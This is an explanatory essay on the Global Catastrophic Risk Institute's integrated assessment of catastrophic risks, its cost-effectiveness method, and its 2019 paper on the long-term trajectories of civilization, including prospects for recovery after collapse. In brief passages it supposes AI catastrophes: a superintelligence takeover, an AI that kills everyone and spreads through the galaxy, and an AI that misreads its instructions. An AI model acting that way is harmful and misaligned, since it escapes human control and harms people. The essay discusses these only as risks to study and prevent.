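# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's integrated assessment and its work on the long-term trajectories of civilization

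## The institute and its case for assessing all catastrophic risks together

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small nonprofit think tank in the United States that studies threats to human civilization as a whole, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid collisions and artificial intelligence (AI). Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011, and Baum still directs it. Researchers commonly study each threat in isolation. Baum and Barrett argue that somebody should also study them together, because budgets are limited and an action against one threat can make another better or worse. They call such a study an integrated assessment. It combines several lines of research to answer a practical question, in this case which actions would most reduce the total risk.

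A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that significantly harms or destroys human civilization at the global scale. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, cite one definition that requires the death of at least a quarter of humanity and another whose minimum lies somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths. They consider both thresholds arbitrary. They think the focus should be on the long-term trajectory, meaning the path civilization takes over the whole future period in which it could exist.

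The related term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it to mean the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some authors use it for extinction alone. Baum and Barrett consider this narrower meaning truer to the word "existential", but it leaves out catastrophes that people survive but never recover from. In practice, global catastrophic risk and existential risk overlap considerably. Baum (2015) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that GCRI concentrates on catastrophes that could cause "major permanent harm", and that some people mean much the same by existential risk.

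GCRI's original mission was to mobilize the world's intellectual and professional resources against the gravest threats, which in practice meant building a community of researchers. In early 2015, Baum announced in *February Newsletter* (2015) that the institute would concentrate on its own research, with the integrated assessment as its new flagship project. Baum's essay *What Are the Best Ways to Prevent Global Catastrophe?* (2015), from the same month, describes three steps. Researchers first analyse how likely the risks are, when they might occur, how severe they would be and how they interact. They then evaluate the actions that could reduce the risks, including their cost and any moral or legal problems. Last, they compare those actions with what others are already doing, to find where extra support would add most.

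The essay's test case is the disagreement between people who believe the biggest risks come from emerging technologies, such as synthetic biology and AI, and people who believe the biggest is global warming. Baum hoped the assessment would help show whether either group was right, and he declined to guess before doing the research. He also warned that a group as small as his would not finish quickly.

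### Expected value and the price of reducing risk

The fullest statement of the method is the paper by Baum and Barrett, which they presented at a colloquium at the University of California, Los Angeles, in March 2017. They begin with ethics. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In their notation:

EV(a) = Σ P(c) · ∬ V(c, s, t) ds dt

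V(c, s, t) = U(c, s, t) · D(c, s, t)

Here, a is an action, c is one of its possible consequences, and P(c) is the probability of that consequence. V is the value of the consequence at place s and time t. The double integral adds up this value over all of space and time. U is utility, commonly understood as welfare or quality of life. D is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If D is below 1, some people's welfare counts for less, for instance because they live far away or far in the future.

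Baum and Barrett set D to 1 everywhere. If U is welfare, the result is time-neutral total utilitarianism, the view that all welfare counts equally whenever it occurs and that the total should be as large as possible. This choice matters because Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years. A catastrophe this century could destroy most of the value of that period, and even more if humanity would otherwise have settled space. Similar reasoning supports longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority.

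They assume this ethics more than they argue for it, and they acknowledge that it has detractors. They also point out that less depends on it than one might think. For example, President Kennedy would have had strong reasons to avoid nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 even if he had given future generations very little weight.

With stakes this large, possibly infinite, the sums become hard to handle. Baum and Barrett therefore turn to a measure of cost-effectiveness, adapted from an article by Barrett. Slightly simplified, it reads:

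ECE(a) = (P₀ − P(a)) ÷ C(a) × X

P₀ is the probability of global catastrophe without the action, P(a) the probability with it, C(a) the cost of the action and X the severity of a global catastrophe. X is the same for any two actions, so it cancels when they are compared, leaving the reduction in probability per unit of cost. People who disagree about how much future generations count can therefore still agree on which action is more cost-effective, because their disagreement affects only X.

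A budget turns the comparison into a knapsack problem. A traveller with one bag must choose the most valuable set of items that fits, and one large item may leave no room for several small ones that are worth more together. The following example uses invented figures, with a budget of 10 and actions whose effects add together.

| Action | Cost | Cut in probability of catastrophe (percentage points) | Cut per unit of cost |
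|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| B | 4 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| C | 3 | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| D | 3 | 0.15 | 0.050 |

Action A has the largest effect of the four and uses the whole budget. B, C and D together also cost 10, and they cut the probability by 0.60 points, more than A does. Without D, B and C would cost 7 and cut the probability by 0.45 points, and the remaining 3 units would buy nothing. A would then be the better choice, even though B and C each give more per unit of cost. The planner therefore has to compare whole sets of actions, not just rank individual actions by cost-effectiveness.

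Baum and Barrett attach two caveats to the formula. First, it assumes that X is the same for every global catastrophe, although some are much worse than others. In the invented example, A would be the better choice if the catastrophe it averts were more than 1.2 times as bad as the one that B, C and D avert. Second, X divided by X is 1 when X is finite, but there is no such simple rule when X is infinite, so it is debatable whether the term still cancels. They leave both problems for a complete analysis.

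The severity problem seems the more damaging of the two in practice, because it affects the ordinary comparisons the method is meant to make. Researchers know little about severity even for asteroid collisions, the best-understood risk. Collisions follow Newtonian mechanics, there is a long record of past impacts, and astronomers survey the sky for asteroids. One 2016 study that Baum and Barrett discuss combined the size, speed, angle and density of possible asteroids, and found that objects only 300 metres across could release 200 megatons of energy, its threshold for a cataclysm. Earlier studies had put the minimum size at one kilometre. But nobody knows what a 200-megaton impact would do to human society over the following months or centuries. Baum and Barrett call the aftermath of catastrophes the largest area of uncertainty in the field.

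### From a list of risks to systems of risk

Baum and Barrett sort the risks into four categories because one action often works against several risks in the same category.

| Category | Examples of risks | Examples of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | Climate change, biodiversity loss | Clean energy, clean agriculture |
| Technology disasters | AI, biotechnology, geoengineering | Safe designs, technology governance |
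| Large-scale violence | Nuclear war, biological war, bioterrorism | Arms control, better international relations |
| Natural disasters | Pandemics, asteroid collision, solar storms | Disaster prevention, societal resilience |

The categories differ in whether the harm is intended and how many acts cause it. Environmental harm is mostly the unintended result of very many small acts, whereas a technology disaster can follow from a handful of acts, and violence is deliberate. Natural disasters do not originate in human action. Baum and Barrett admit that the categories fit loosely in places.

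An action that reduces several risks at once is a risk-risk synergy. Baum and Barrett's main example is increasing societal resilience, which can be done in broadly two ways. The first is to keep civilization running through the disaster, for instance with spare capacity in supply chains and sturdier infrastructure. Key nodes such as electrical transformers and ports need particular attention because damage there spreads through the whole network. The second is to help survivors manage locally if global civilization fails. Nuclear war, a large asteroid and a volcanic eruption could all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so food stocks and ways of growing food without normal agriculture would help after any of them. GCRI treats the aftermath of catastrophe as one research topic for the same reason. Resilience doesn't help if the initial disaster kills everyone, but Baum and Barrett believe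 only a small portion of the risks are like this. One is a takeover by artificial superintelligence, which is AI much more intelligent than humans.

Synergies also make some decisions less dependent on precise risk estimates. If food stocks would help after both a nuclear war and a volcanic eruption, a planner can support them without knowing which is more likely. The planner still needs to know the sizes of the risks to compare food stocks with other measures, such as arms control.

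Accurate estimates matter more in risk-risk tradeoffs, where an action reduces one risk and raises another. A 2019 article on Baum's *Publications* page examines the use of nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids. A programme to keep the explosives ready could prevent an impact, but it might also make violent conflict more likely. Whether it makes the world safer depends on which effect is larger, and a poor estimate of either could reverse the answer. Deciding whether to launch a superintelligence involves the same kind of tradeoff, because it might cause a catastrophe or prevent several others.

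Baum and Barrett first asked what the risks are, how big they are, which actions can reduce them and by how much. Because of these connections, they end by asking the same questions about systems of risk and suites of actions. This makes the assessment more complicated than the knapsack problem. In the example above, B, C and D together are better than A only because their effects add up. If B and C both protected the same food supply, some of their benefit would overlap, and an overlap of more than 0.10 points would make A the better choice. A systemic assessment would have to estimate the effects of combinations of actions, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as actions are added. Baum and Barrett do not offer a procedure for this.

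Cremer and Kemp (2024) also question the foundations of the wider field. They object to modelling threats one by one and to using expected value for decisions under deep uncertainty, and they argue that defining existential risk in terms of lost value ties the field to one group's values. The move to systems of risk partly answers the objection about separate threats, but the other two still apply to a method that begins with an expected-value equation and a discount factor of 1.

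### The case for working on one risk

Most people in the field specialise, and for good reasons. Much of the useful knowledge applies to only one risk, such as how to deflect an asteroid, verify a treaty on nuclear warheads, or design an AI system with safe goals. An integrated assessment also depends on specialists' estimates, and if those are poor, putting them side by side will not improve them.

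GiveWell (2014), which advises donors, felt that it understood philanthropy's likely effect on individual risks somewhat better than its effect on global catastrophic risks in general, but it had no view on which was the better target. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, in an update on its plans for this area, gave the highest priority to a full-time hire for biosecurity. It put issues that cut across several risks in a second group, together with AI, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, but it had not concluded that cross-risk work was worth less.

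Baum accepted part of the argument from the beginning. People differ in their abilities and opportunities, he wrote in 2015, so there may be no single most important risk, and it can be right for some to work on emerging technologies while others work on global warming. But specialists who look only at their own field, however skilled, cannot tell whether the next dollar would do more good in another field, or whether a measure that looks safe in theirs creates danger elsewhere. The assessment was meant to answer those questions.

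### Three routes to practice

Baum and Barrett wanted the assessment to have practical use, and they describe three ways of getting its results used. In the direct approach, researchers present their findings to decision-makers, who act on them. This sometimes works. Mikhail Gorbachev reported that research on nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, influenced him to act on nuclear weapons. But the approach often fails, because many people do not share the ethics of undiscounted expected value, and some have political or economic reasons to reject what risk analysts tell them.

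The second route, mainstreaming, attaches a neglected issue to one that already has attention. Specialists in natural hazards developed it for communities that cared more about economic development than about floods or earthquakes. Baum and Barrett saw an opening to discuss nuclear war again in the 2014 Ukraine crisis, which revived interest in relations between the United States and Russia. They thought concern about automation and unemployment might create a similar opening to discuss superintelligence.

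The third route relies on co-benefits, which are advantages of an action unrelated to catastrophe. Cycling and walking improve health and save energy, so a campaigner can recommend them without mentioning global risk. The approach can work even on people who are indifferent to the subject. However, it can only promote measures with attractive side effects, and the most cost-effective measures may not be among them.

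All three routes require two-way conversation between researchers and officials, and the researchers use what they learn to update the knapsack problem. If officials explain that they cannot take some action, the researchers drop it from the list of options. If officials could take it but are reluctant, the researchers add the effort of persuading them to the resources the action requires.

### What became of the assessment

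GCRI never seems to have completed the integrated assessment. Baum's *Publications* page, which includes research items into 2026, describes the paper with Barrett as the concept for the project and initial work on it, and lists no finished assessment of all the risks. GCRI's archived posts under the heading of integrated assessment run from the project's launch in February 2015 to a newsletter of January 2018.

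GCRI reported in its *February Newsletter* of 2016 that it had produced nine peer-reviewed articles and two book chapters in the first year of its new direction. Much of this work, however, dealt with single risks, partly because of funding. In July 2016, Baum noted in *Updates*, a running log on his website, that he was mostly writing papers on AI under a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on such risks. In its plans for 2019, GCRI still aspired to cover all the risks but said it could work only on some for the time being.

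GCRI did produce parts of the programme. Besides the study of nuclear explosives and asteroids, it produced a 2018 analysis of how a future form of nanotechnology would affect several risks at once, and a 2023 report by Rumtin Sepasspour on policy for all hazards together. Larger organisations have produced their own surveys. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), written for the research organisation RAND, has nineteen authors. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), specialists write on five risks, from climate change to near-Earth asteroids. GCRI has never had staff on that scale, and its core team peaked at five in 2021 and 2022.

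According to GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum was the only remaining member of the core team by the end of 2024. Barrett had left for a post in the US Department of Homeland Security but remained an adviser. Baum described a "siloed environment more interested in targeted work on specific risks", but he also took full responsibility for the institute's size and said that it could have done much differently. GCRI had considered disbanding but decided to continue because somebody still needed to compare the risks and trace their connections, and because work in silos can raise one risk while reducing another. Baum's account is candid, but it comes only from the institute and does not establish how much the funding climate and the institute's own choices were each to blame.

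Since then Baum has moved towards political science. From April 2025 to July 2026 he published seven articles in a GCRI series on democracy and global catastrophic risk, including *Government procedure and global catastrophic risk*, *Political corruption and global catastrophic risk* and *Political organizing and global catastrophic risk*. In a statement for the 250th anniversary of the United States, Baum (2026) names extreme catastrophe and the loss of democracy as the two fundamental threats to the country. He also argues that experts who give politically neutral advice straight to officials, as he did for most of his career, leave ordinary citizens out and build no political strength for when officials go wrong. This criticism of the direct approach goes well beyond the doubts of 2017, and his remedy is to help organise citizens.

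Baum's evidence is mainly historical. He believes that citizens' campaigns for nuclear arms control in the 1980s helped to end the Cold War. Climate advocates in the 2010s succeeded only after they shifted their focus from insiders to the grassroots. Causes are hard to separate in cases like these. Baum also gives a counterexample, public opposition to nuclear power, which he thinks is harmful because it rests on mistaken ideas about the risks of different energy sources. Organised citizens therefore need sound comparisons between risks as much as officials do.

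GCRI continues to take the cross-risk approach on a smaller scale. In August 2026 it published *The Complex Relationship Between Militaries and Global Catastrophic Risk*, which Baum wrote with four colleagues from military affairs and international security. They survey how armed forces affect catastrophic risk in general, through war, research and development, environmental damage, activity in outer space and help with disaster management.

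## Four long-term trajectories of civilization

Baum and Barrett did not settle how much worse one global catastrophe is than another. To answer that, researchers need some idea of the future each catastrophe would cut off or change. On 9 September 2017, Baum led a discussion on long-term trajectories at a workshop on existential risk at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden. Olle Häggström of Chalmers and Anders Sandberg of the University of Oxford hosted the workshop and coauthored the resulting paper. Its fourteen authors work in fields from economics and political science to computer science.

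In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) try to turn the subject into a field of study. They complain that research on the human future rarely extends beyond the next few decades, and they compare this to a drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. They sort the possible futures into four classes, each drawing on a different body of scholarship.

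| Class of trajectory | What happens | Main scholarship |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Civilization stays broadly as it is into the distant future | Demography, economics, sustainability science |
| Catastrophe | One or more events significantly harm civilization | Studies of global catastrophes and their aftermath |
| Technological transformation | Radical breakthroughs put civilization on a fundamentally different course | Futures studies |
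| Astronomical | Civilization expands beyond Earth into the accessible cosmos | Astrobiology |

The authors think few scenarios fall outside all four classes, but they acknowledge that some belong to more than one. Overlap is hard to avoid because catastrophes are defined by harm, transformations by technology and astronomical trajectories by location. An AI that killed everyone and then spread through the galaxy would arguably fit all three definitions.

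### What the curves measure

Dictionaries describe civilization as an advanced state of cultural, social and technological development. "Human" is harder to define over long periods, because humanity's descendants will probably become a different species through genetic drift, and people may also engineer successors, including robots. Baum and colleagues therefore use "human civilization" for any civilization that traces back to the current human population, whoever or whatever leads it.

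This definition means they don't have to ask at every step whether a future civilization is still human. It also allows humanity to end without human civilization ending. If machines built by humans wiped out humanity and developed their own civilization, that civilization would seem to qualify as human. Yet the paper lists runaway AI among the extinction risks, and it describes extinction as population, economic production and quality of life all falling to zero.

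"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" draws each trajectory as a curve, with time on the horizontal axis and the size of civilization on the vertical. The vertical axis has no unit, because economic production, or even population, may mean little in a civilization of digital minds, and because people with different ethical views would want to plot different things. For example, if the population doubles while average welfare falls by a quarter, total welfare rises by half, so the direction of the curve depends on whether it plots the total or the average. Some people care most about the worst-off, nature, or reducing suffering, and others value humanity's survival but not its size.

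Because the curves' height has no unit, people with all these views can use the same diagrams, but nobody can check the height against data. The 2019 paper presents the curves only as rough illustrations. Baum and Barrett had built time-neutral total utilitarianism into their method, but the 2019 paper uses it only as an example, and some of its fourteen authors reject it.

### Status quo and catastrophe

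In a status quo trajectory, neither the state of civilization nor its underlying trends change radically, so people today would still recognise its important features. Some change is allowed. In 2017 the United Nations gave a 95% prediction interval of roughly 9.5 to 13.5 billion for world population in 2100, and Baum and colleagues would count either figure as status quo.

"Long-term trajectories of human civilization" argues that a status quo trajectory is unlikely to last. The Sun is growing warmer and larger and will make Earth uninhabitable in somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion years. The paper argues that the status quo will probably end well before then. Major extinction events have occurred often enough in Earth's history to make another billion years of the status quo unlikely, and the current pace of technological and social change suggests a major transformation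 relatively soon. Agriculture and industry have already changed civilization's course.

"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" also considers how its argument could be wrong. The status quo could last a long time if past upheavals are a poor guide to the future, civilization has become good at avoiding or absorbing disasters, and radical technologies and space travel prove out of reach. But the paper argues that people are at least as likely to overestimate the status quo's durability, because it naturally looks robust to those who live in it.

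Much depends on what counts as the status quo. World population, for example, is growing at a decreasing rate, so continuity could mean that the number stays the same, that it keeps growing, or that growth keeps slowing. Some forecasts of environmental collapse simply extend current trends, as do some forecasts of transformative AI. The authors call it a matter of interpretation whether today's civilization continues that of 1,000, 100 or even 20 years ago. To some extent, their conclusion follows from the definition, since hardly anything stays recognisable for a million years, although the limit set by the Sun applies under any definition.

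A stable world is not necessarily good. "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" cites an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, many of them from factory farms. If animal welfare counts, the total value of the present world may be negative, although cultured meat could change that.

In January 2026 Baum published a commentary, *The importance of statusquotastrophe*, on research finding that many Americans believe the status quo is already catastrophic. The 2019 paper, by contrast, describes people's experience today as decidedly positive in total, and cites research in which even prostitutes in the slums of Calcutta reported a reasonable quality of life. Both findings could be right, because people can be fairly content with their own lives and still think that society is in a catastrophic state. The belief does not put the United States on a catastrophe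 trajectory, but it is a problem for anyone who campaigns to protect civilization as it is, because people who consider the present a catastrophe may see little in it to protect.

Catastrophe trajectories range from human extinction to sub-extinction catastrophes, which some people survive. The survivors' future depends largely on whether they keep or regain agriculture and industry.

### Technological transformation

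Baum and colleagues reserve the technological transformation class for technologies that would fundamentally change civilization, and count ordinary technological progress as part of the status quo. They discuss three transformative technologies.

The first is atomically precise manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology that would assemble materials atom by atom. Some scientists doubt that it is feasible. Its supporters point to ribosomes, the structures in living cells that build proteins, and to microscopes that can already assemble atoms in a rudimentary way. If it worked, it could make clean energy and many other goods abundant, but it could also mass-produce weapons.

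Biotechnology could transform civilization by changing people. Cochlear implants already let deaf people hear, and some people take drugs such as modafinil to sharpen their thinking. Later techniques might produce beings that far outperform humans. Here, AI means superintelligence, or systems with much greater than human power to change the world.

The technologies could also speed up each other's development. Advanced AI could help develop the other two, and biotechnology might help researchers simulate human brains in detail on computers.

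The results could be very good. Transformative technology might end poverty and disease, and minds running on computers might experience thousands of years in a few calendar years. More controversially, the authors suggest it may be possible to replace humanity with something superior. But a civilization confined to Earth has limited matter and sunlight, and it would end at about the same time as a status quo civilization that lasted as long as possible.

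The results could also be catastrophic. Engineered pathogens or uncontrolled AI could do more damage than natural disasters or older technologies, so "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" considers extinction or the loss of agriculture and industry more likely in such cases. For a given amount of damage, though, the paper projects a similar later trajectory whatever the cause.

The paper makes one exception, for trajectories with negative value. Quality of life, unlike population, can fall below zero. The paper calls an experience negative if, all else equal, the person would rather be unconscious, as patients in surgery would. Few people live like that today. Transformative technology could change this if it let a small group enslave everyone else, or if an AI designed to make people happy made them miserable because its model of human psychology was wrong. On a measure of total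 welfare, such a future is worse than extinction, and it gets worse as civilization grows or lasts longer.

### Expansion into space

An outpost on Mars that needs supplies from Earth hardly affects the long-term trajectory, because it would fail when civilization on Earth does. A few small, self-sufficient colonies farther from the Sun could outlast Earth, but civilization would then continue only on a small scale. The trajectory changes greatly if colonies can grow to rival Earth and found more colonies. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that 22% of Sun-like stars have Earth-like planets, which would give the galaxy billions of places to settle. Digital minds might not even need Earth-like planets.

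If every colony founded new ones at a steady rate, civilization would grow exponentially. The authors give a geometric reason why this could not continue. Suppose that civilization already gets the greatest possible value, v, from each unit of volume, and that it expands in all directions at its maximum speed, s. After a time t it fills at most a sphere of radius st, so its total value V has an upper limit:

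V(t) ≤ v · (4/3)π(st)³

Value therefore grows at most with the cube of the time since departure. This limit rises by about 0.3% a year after 1,000 years and by about 0.0003% a year after a million. Civilization could grow faster for a while if it were still learning to use each region better, but once it could improve no further, only expanding into new regions could add value.

Physics also appears to limit how long civilization can last. "Long-term trajectories of human civilization" estimates that all stars will stop shining in about 10¹⁴ years and that proton decay will end matter in its current form in about 10³⁶ years. It describes escape to another universe as speculative and unlikely to work. Expansion into space could also go badly much earlier, because space is less hospitable than Earth and may favour oppressive regimes and violent conflict. A larger civilization could therefore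 mean more suffering.

### What to do with the cosmos

The trajectories describe where civilization could go, but not what it should do when it gets there. Baum and Owe (2022) propose an answer in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, and Baum published a paper of the same title under his own name in the journal *Futures* in April 2026. In the 2022 preprint, they imagine a genie that will grant one wish and can do anything the laws of physics allow, but cannot reason about morality. If people asked it to fill the cosmos with as much moral value as possible, it might begin by replacing them, since humans did not evolve for that purpose.

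Baum and Owe suggest dividing the cosmos. People would preserve Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and rearrange everything else to produce the most value. They see this as a compromise in which neither side gives up much. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and the universe has at least 100 billion galaxies, so even a preserve the size of the Milky Way could leave almost all of the accessible cosmos for producing value. The division would also be a hedge, because life on Earth could go on even if an AI misread its instructions and filled the rest of space with worthless smiley faces. And a compromise might prevent a war over how to use the cosmos.

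They call the case strong but not definitive. They admit that they cannot rule out an objection from people who want the most value everywhere, which is that Earth should not be exempt. They are more sceptical of the view that the whole cosmos should be left in its natural state, because they think a living planet is clearly better than a dead one.

Humans would give up more under the compromise than the preserve's small share of the cosmos suggests. Earth's life could not spread beyond the preserve, although settling other worlds is part of what attracts many people to space. The proposal also leaves open what kind of value to maximise, which may be the harder question. One variant gives each moral outlook its own slice of the cosmos. Another, called "Indigenous Cosmic Cheese", leaves holes around any other places worth preserving, such as inhabited planets.

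### What a delay costs

Baum and his co-authors use four growth curves to show what happens if technological transformation or space settlement comes late. In each case civilization doubles every period, so its size at time t is 2ᵗ, or 2ᵗ⁻ⁿ if it starts n periods late. The cases differ in what stops the growth. The table below uses invented numbers, with civilization at size 1 in period 0 if on time and in period 3 if late.

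| What stops the growth | On time | Three periods late | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,024 at period 10, still doubling | 128 at period 10, still doubling | Always one eighth of the size |
| A maximum size of 1,024 | Full size from period 10 | Full size from period 13 | About 3 × 1,024 in total, but no lasting difference in size |
| A fixed date, period 10 | Stays at 1,024 | Stays at 128 | One eighth of the size from then on |
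| A crash at period 10 | 1,024, then zero | 128, then zero | One eighth of the size until the crash |

Without a size limit, a delay of n periods divides the size by 2ⁿ, which is 8 when n is 3. With a maximum size K, the delayed civilization catches up, but it has spent n fewer periods at full size, so the cumulative loss is about nK. This loss is large if K is large, but it may be a tiny share of the total. For a civilization that stays at full size for 10¹⁴ years, a delay of 10,000 years reduces the total by one part in ten billion.

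Each curve corresponds to a different possibility for the cosmos. Civilization might fill every habitable place (a maximum size), the expansion of the universe might carry the remaining galaxies out of reach (a fixed date), or space might become uninhabitable (a crash). Baum and colleagues consider some version of the crash most likely for civilization as a whole. They expect any region to fill up long before the crash, so the settled core would follow the curve with a maximum size.

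The loss of seven eighths therefore seems a poor guide to losses on the cosmic scale. It requires civilization to keep doubling until the end, which the geometric argument rules out once value per unit of volume has reached its maximum. If civilization instead expands at the cubic rate for a billion years and then has to stop, starting a million years late leaves it (0.999)³ times as large, a loss of about 0.3%. That loss could still be far more than everything on Earth. Baum called the stakes "quite literally astronomical", according to *New paper*, a blog post by his co-author Sotala that excerpts GCRI's press release.

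These figures hold only if a late start changes nothing else. A delay could be better if it prevented a future with negative value, or if people used the time to work out what they wanted from the cosmos, which Baum and Owe think may have some merit. In the cubic example, a million years of reflection would make up for the lost time if civilization survived the wait and became just over 0.3% better as a result.

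## Whether preventing extinction should outrank preventing lasting collapse

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between them is much larger than the difference between killing 99% and killing no one, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Anyone who gives future welfare the same weight as present welfare therefore has a strong reason to put preventing extinction first.

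Bostrom takes a similar view of disasters that humanity has survived. He points out that the 1918 flu and the two world wars hardly show on a graph of world population since 1900. As Cremer and Kemp note in *Democratising Risk* (2024), he called such disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". But he gives priority to preventing permanent collapse as well as extinction, since his definition of existential risk covers both. He and GCRI therefore agree that permanent collapse would be among the worst outcomes. They disagree about catastrophes that seem to have no lasting effect.

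Baum and Barrett reply that Parfit's argument assumes the surviving 1% would quickly rebuild. If they never did, the loss would be nearly as large as the loss from extinction. They argue against Bostrom that a disaster should be judged by how the future differs from the one that would have happened otherwise, not by how visible the disaster is on a graph. By that measure, even a small loss becomes very large if it persists.

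Baum and Barrett extend this by comparing the certainty of saving one life with a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction. If only the roughly eight billion people alive today count, that chance is worth about 0.8 lives, so the two options are close. Counting future generations seems to favour preventing extinction. But saving one life could also have effects that last indefinitely, and they leave the question open.

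The reply to Parfit is the stronger of the two because it identifies how the loss would become permanent. The reply to Bostrom shows only that a smaller disaster could have lasting effects, which might be good or bad. If nobody can tell which, those effects give little guidance on what to prevent.

### Five claims about priorities

Baum and colleagues restate the dispute as five claims about what people should prioritise today. They assess these claims using time-neutral total utilitarianism, again only as an illustration.

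| Claim | What to prioritise | When the claim would hold |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reducing the risk of human extinction | People can affect extinction risks, and catastrophes with survivors would not change the long-term trajectory |
| B | Reducing the risk of catastrophes that permanently end advanced civilization | People can affect these risks, and survivors are unlikely to recover advanced civilization |
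| C | Speeding up technological breakthroughs and making sure they improve welfare | People can influence the breakthroughs |
| D | Speeding up space settlement and making sure it improves welfare | People can influence space settlement |
| E | Improving welfare in the near term | People have no significant way to affect catastrophes, breakthroughs or space settlement |

The conditions for B, C and D could all hold at once, so they do not produce a ranking. For example, even if people can influence space settlement, funding it may not be the best use of money. Earlier in the paper, the authors say that C requires breakthroughs to come before any catastrophe, and that D requires space settlement to come before both.

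The paper argues that E is doubtful because there are many opportunities to affect the long-term trajectory. On the main dispute, it tentatively concludes that A may be false and B may be true. Extinction risks "may not be categorically more important than large sub-extinction risks". Which risk should get funding would then depend on the particular opportunities.

Because of the word "categorically", A's condition fails if a catastrophe with survivors has any long-term effect, and the authors think such a catastrophe would probably at least delay space settlement. Extinction could still be a hundred times worse. Parfit's claim was about the size of the difference, which depends on how likely survivors are to recover.

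### The evidence on recovery

Survivors of a catastrophe would first need food and water, which most people today get through civilization. If supplies failed, subsistence farmers and hunter-gatherers might do best, along with people in well-stocked bunkers. Baum and colleagues find it persuasive that even a chain of disasters could not easily cause extinction without one decisive event, but they caution that unprecedented catastrophes are difficult to assess.

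There must also be enough survivors for the population to last. Biologists define a minimum viable population as the smallest isolated group with a high chance, usually above 90%, of surviving for many generations. Estimates for humans range from 150 to 40,000, and some researchers reject any fixed number. Perhaps only 70 people founded the populations of the Americas and of Polynesia, which suggests that a few hundred could be enough in a favourable environment. Survivors would have to live close enough together to have children, so many small bunkers scattered around the world might not help much. A small island population could last for generations and still die out in a later disaster.

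The prospects for agriculture are fairly good. Survivors would remember that farming works, and libraries would hold instructions. They would also have crops and livestock that farmers have improved over thousands of years. Damaged soils and depleted phosphorus, an essential fertiliser, would make farming harder at first.

If survivors lost agriculture for a long time, they might need the right climate to develop it again. Over the past million years, warm periods called interglacials have occurred roughly every 100,000 years and lasted about 15,000 years. Humans have had similar mental abilities for 250,000 to 300,000 years, a span that includes three interglacials. They developed agriculture only in the present one, the Holocene, which began about 10,000 years ago and has been unusually stable. Baum and colleagues therefore suggest, as a rough starting estimate, that one interglacial in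 three is suitable for developing agriculture, but they warn that the data are too sparse to draw a reliable conclusion.

Even at that estimate, a population that survived long enough would probably succeed eventually. If each interglacial independently offered a one-in-three chance of success, the probability of ten failures in a row would be (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. But ten interglacials take about a million years, and a small population might not last that long. Greenhouse gases could also extend the present warm period by 30,000 to 500,000 years, but the climate would differ from the one in which farming began.

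Industry is the larger obstacle because it arose independently only once, in Britain, although it followed agriculture within a few thousand years. The Chinese, Greek, Indian and Roman civilizations had advanced learning and large trading networks but never industrialised. Historians variously credit Britain's expensive labour and cheap energy, its scientific culture and institutions, or all of these together. If industry needed many conditions at once, survivors might not meet them again. But the single origin is weak evidence that industry is hard to develop because, as the authors note, it may have spread too quickly for any other society to develop it independently.

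Survivors would also have different resources. People have already burned the cheapest and most accessible fossil fuels and mined the best ores. But much of the metal is still in cities and landfills, often in a more useful form than ore, and rivers and wind could supply energy. Some of the scrap would be hard to use, since even medieval European forges could not melt iron. Survivors would at least know from the ruins that industry is possible. On balance, Baum and colleagues expect later civilizations to be smaller, mainly because fossil fuels would be depleted, but they have little confidence in this.

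They summarise these judgements in probability curves without numbers, and they drew the one for agriculture by hand to emphasise how tentative it is. It shows a substantial chance that survivors never lose agriculture and a much smaller chance that they lose it for good. The curve for industry, which assumes that agriculture is present, shows only a small chance that industry survives the catastrophe and roughly even odds that survivors regain it if they lose it. The curves are expert guesses, and the even odds for industry limit their support for claim B, which requires recovery to be unlikely.

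Some later writers are more optimistic. In a 2020 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez considered it very unlikely that a collapse would lead directly to extinction. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that survivors would probably rebuild even after an extreme catastrophe, although he worries about the loss of easily accessible coal. If Rodriguez is right, catastrophes with survivors make up more of the total risk, though each matters less in the long run if survivors usually rebuild, as MacAskill expects.

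### What the odds of recovery decide

A simple calculation, with illustrative assumptions and figures that do not come from GCRI, shows how much the comparison between collapse and extinction depends on recovery. Suppose that survivors of a collapse recover with probability r, and that a recovered civilization achieves as much as it would have without the catastrophe, despite the delay. Suppose also that a civilization that never recovers achieves almost nothing by comparison. The expected loss from a collapse is then about 1 − r times the loss from extinction.

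In the earlier budget example, A cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.50 percentage points, and B, C and D together cut it by 0.60 for the same money. Let A now prevent extinction and the other three actions prevent collapse. The three are better only if

0.60 × (1 − r) > 0.50

which requires r to be below one in six.

| Probability of recovery (r) | Loss from collapse, as a share of the loss from extinction | B, C and D, in points of extinction risk | Better choice |
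|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | B, C and D |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.54 | B, C and D |
| 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.50 | Equal |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | A |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.06 | A |

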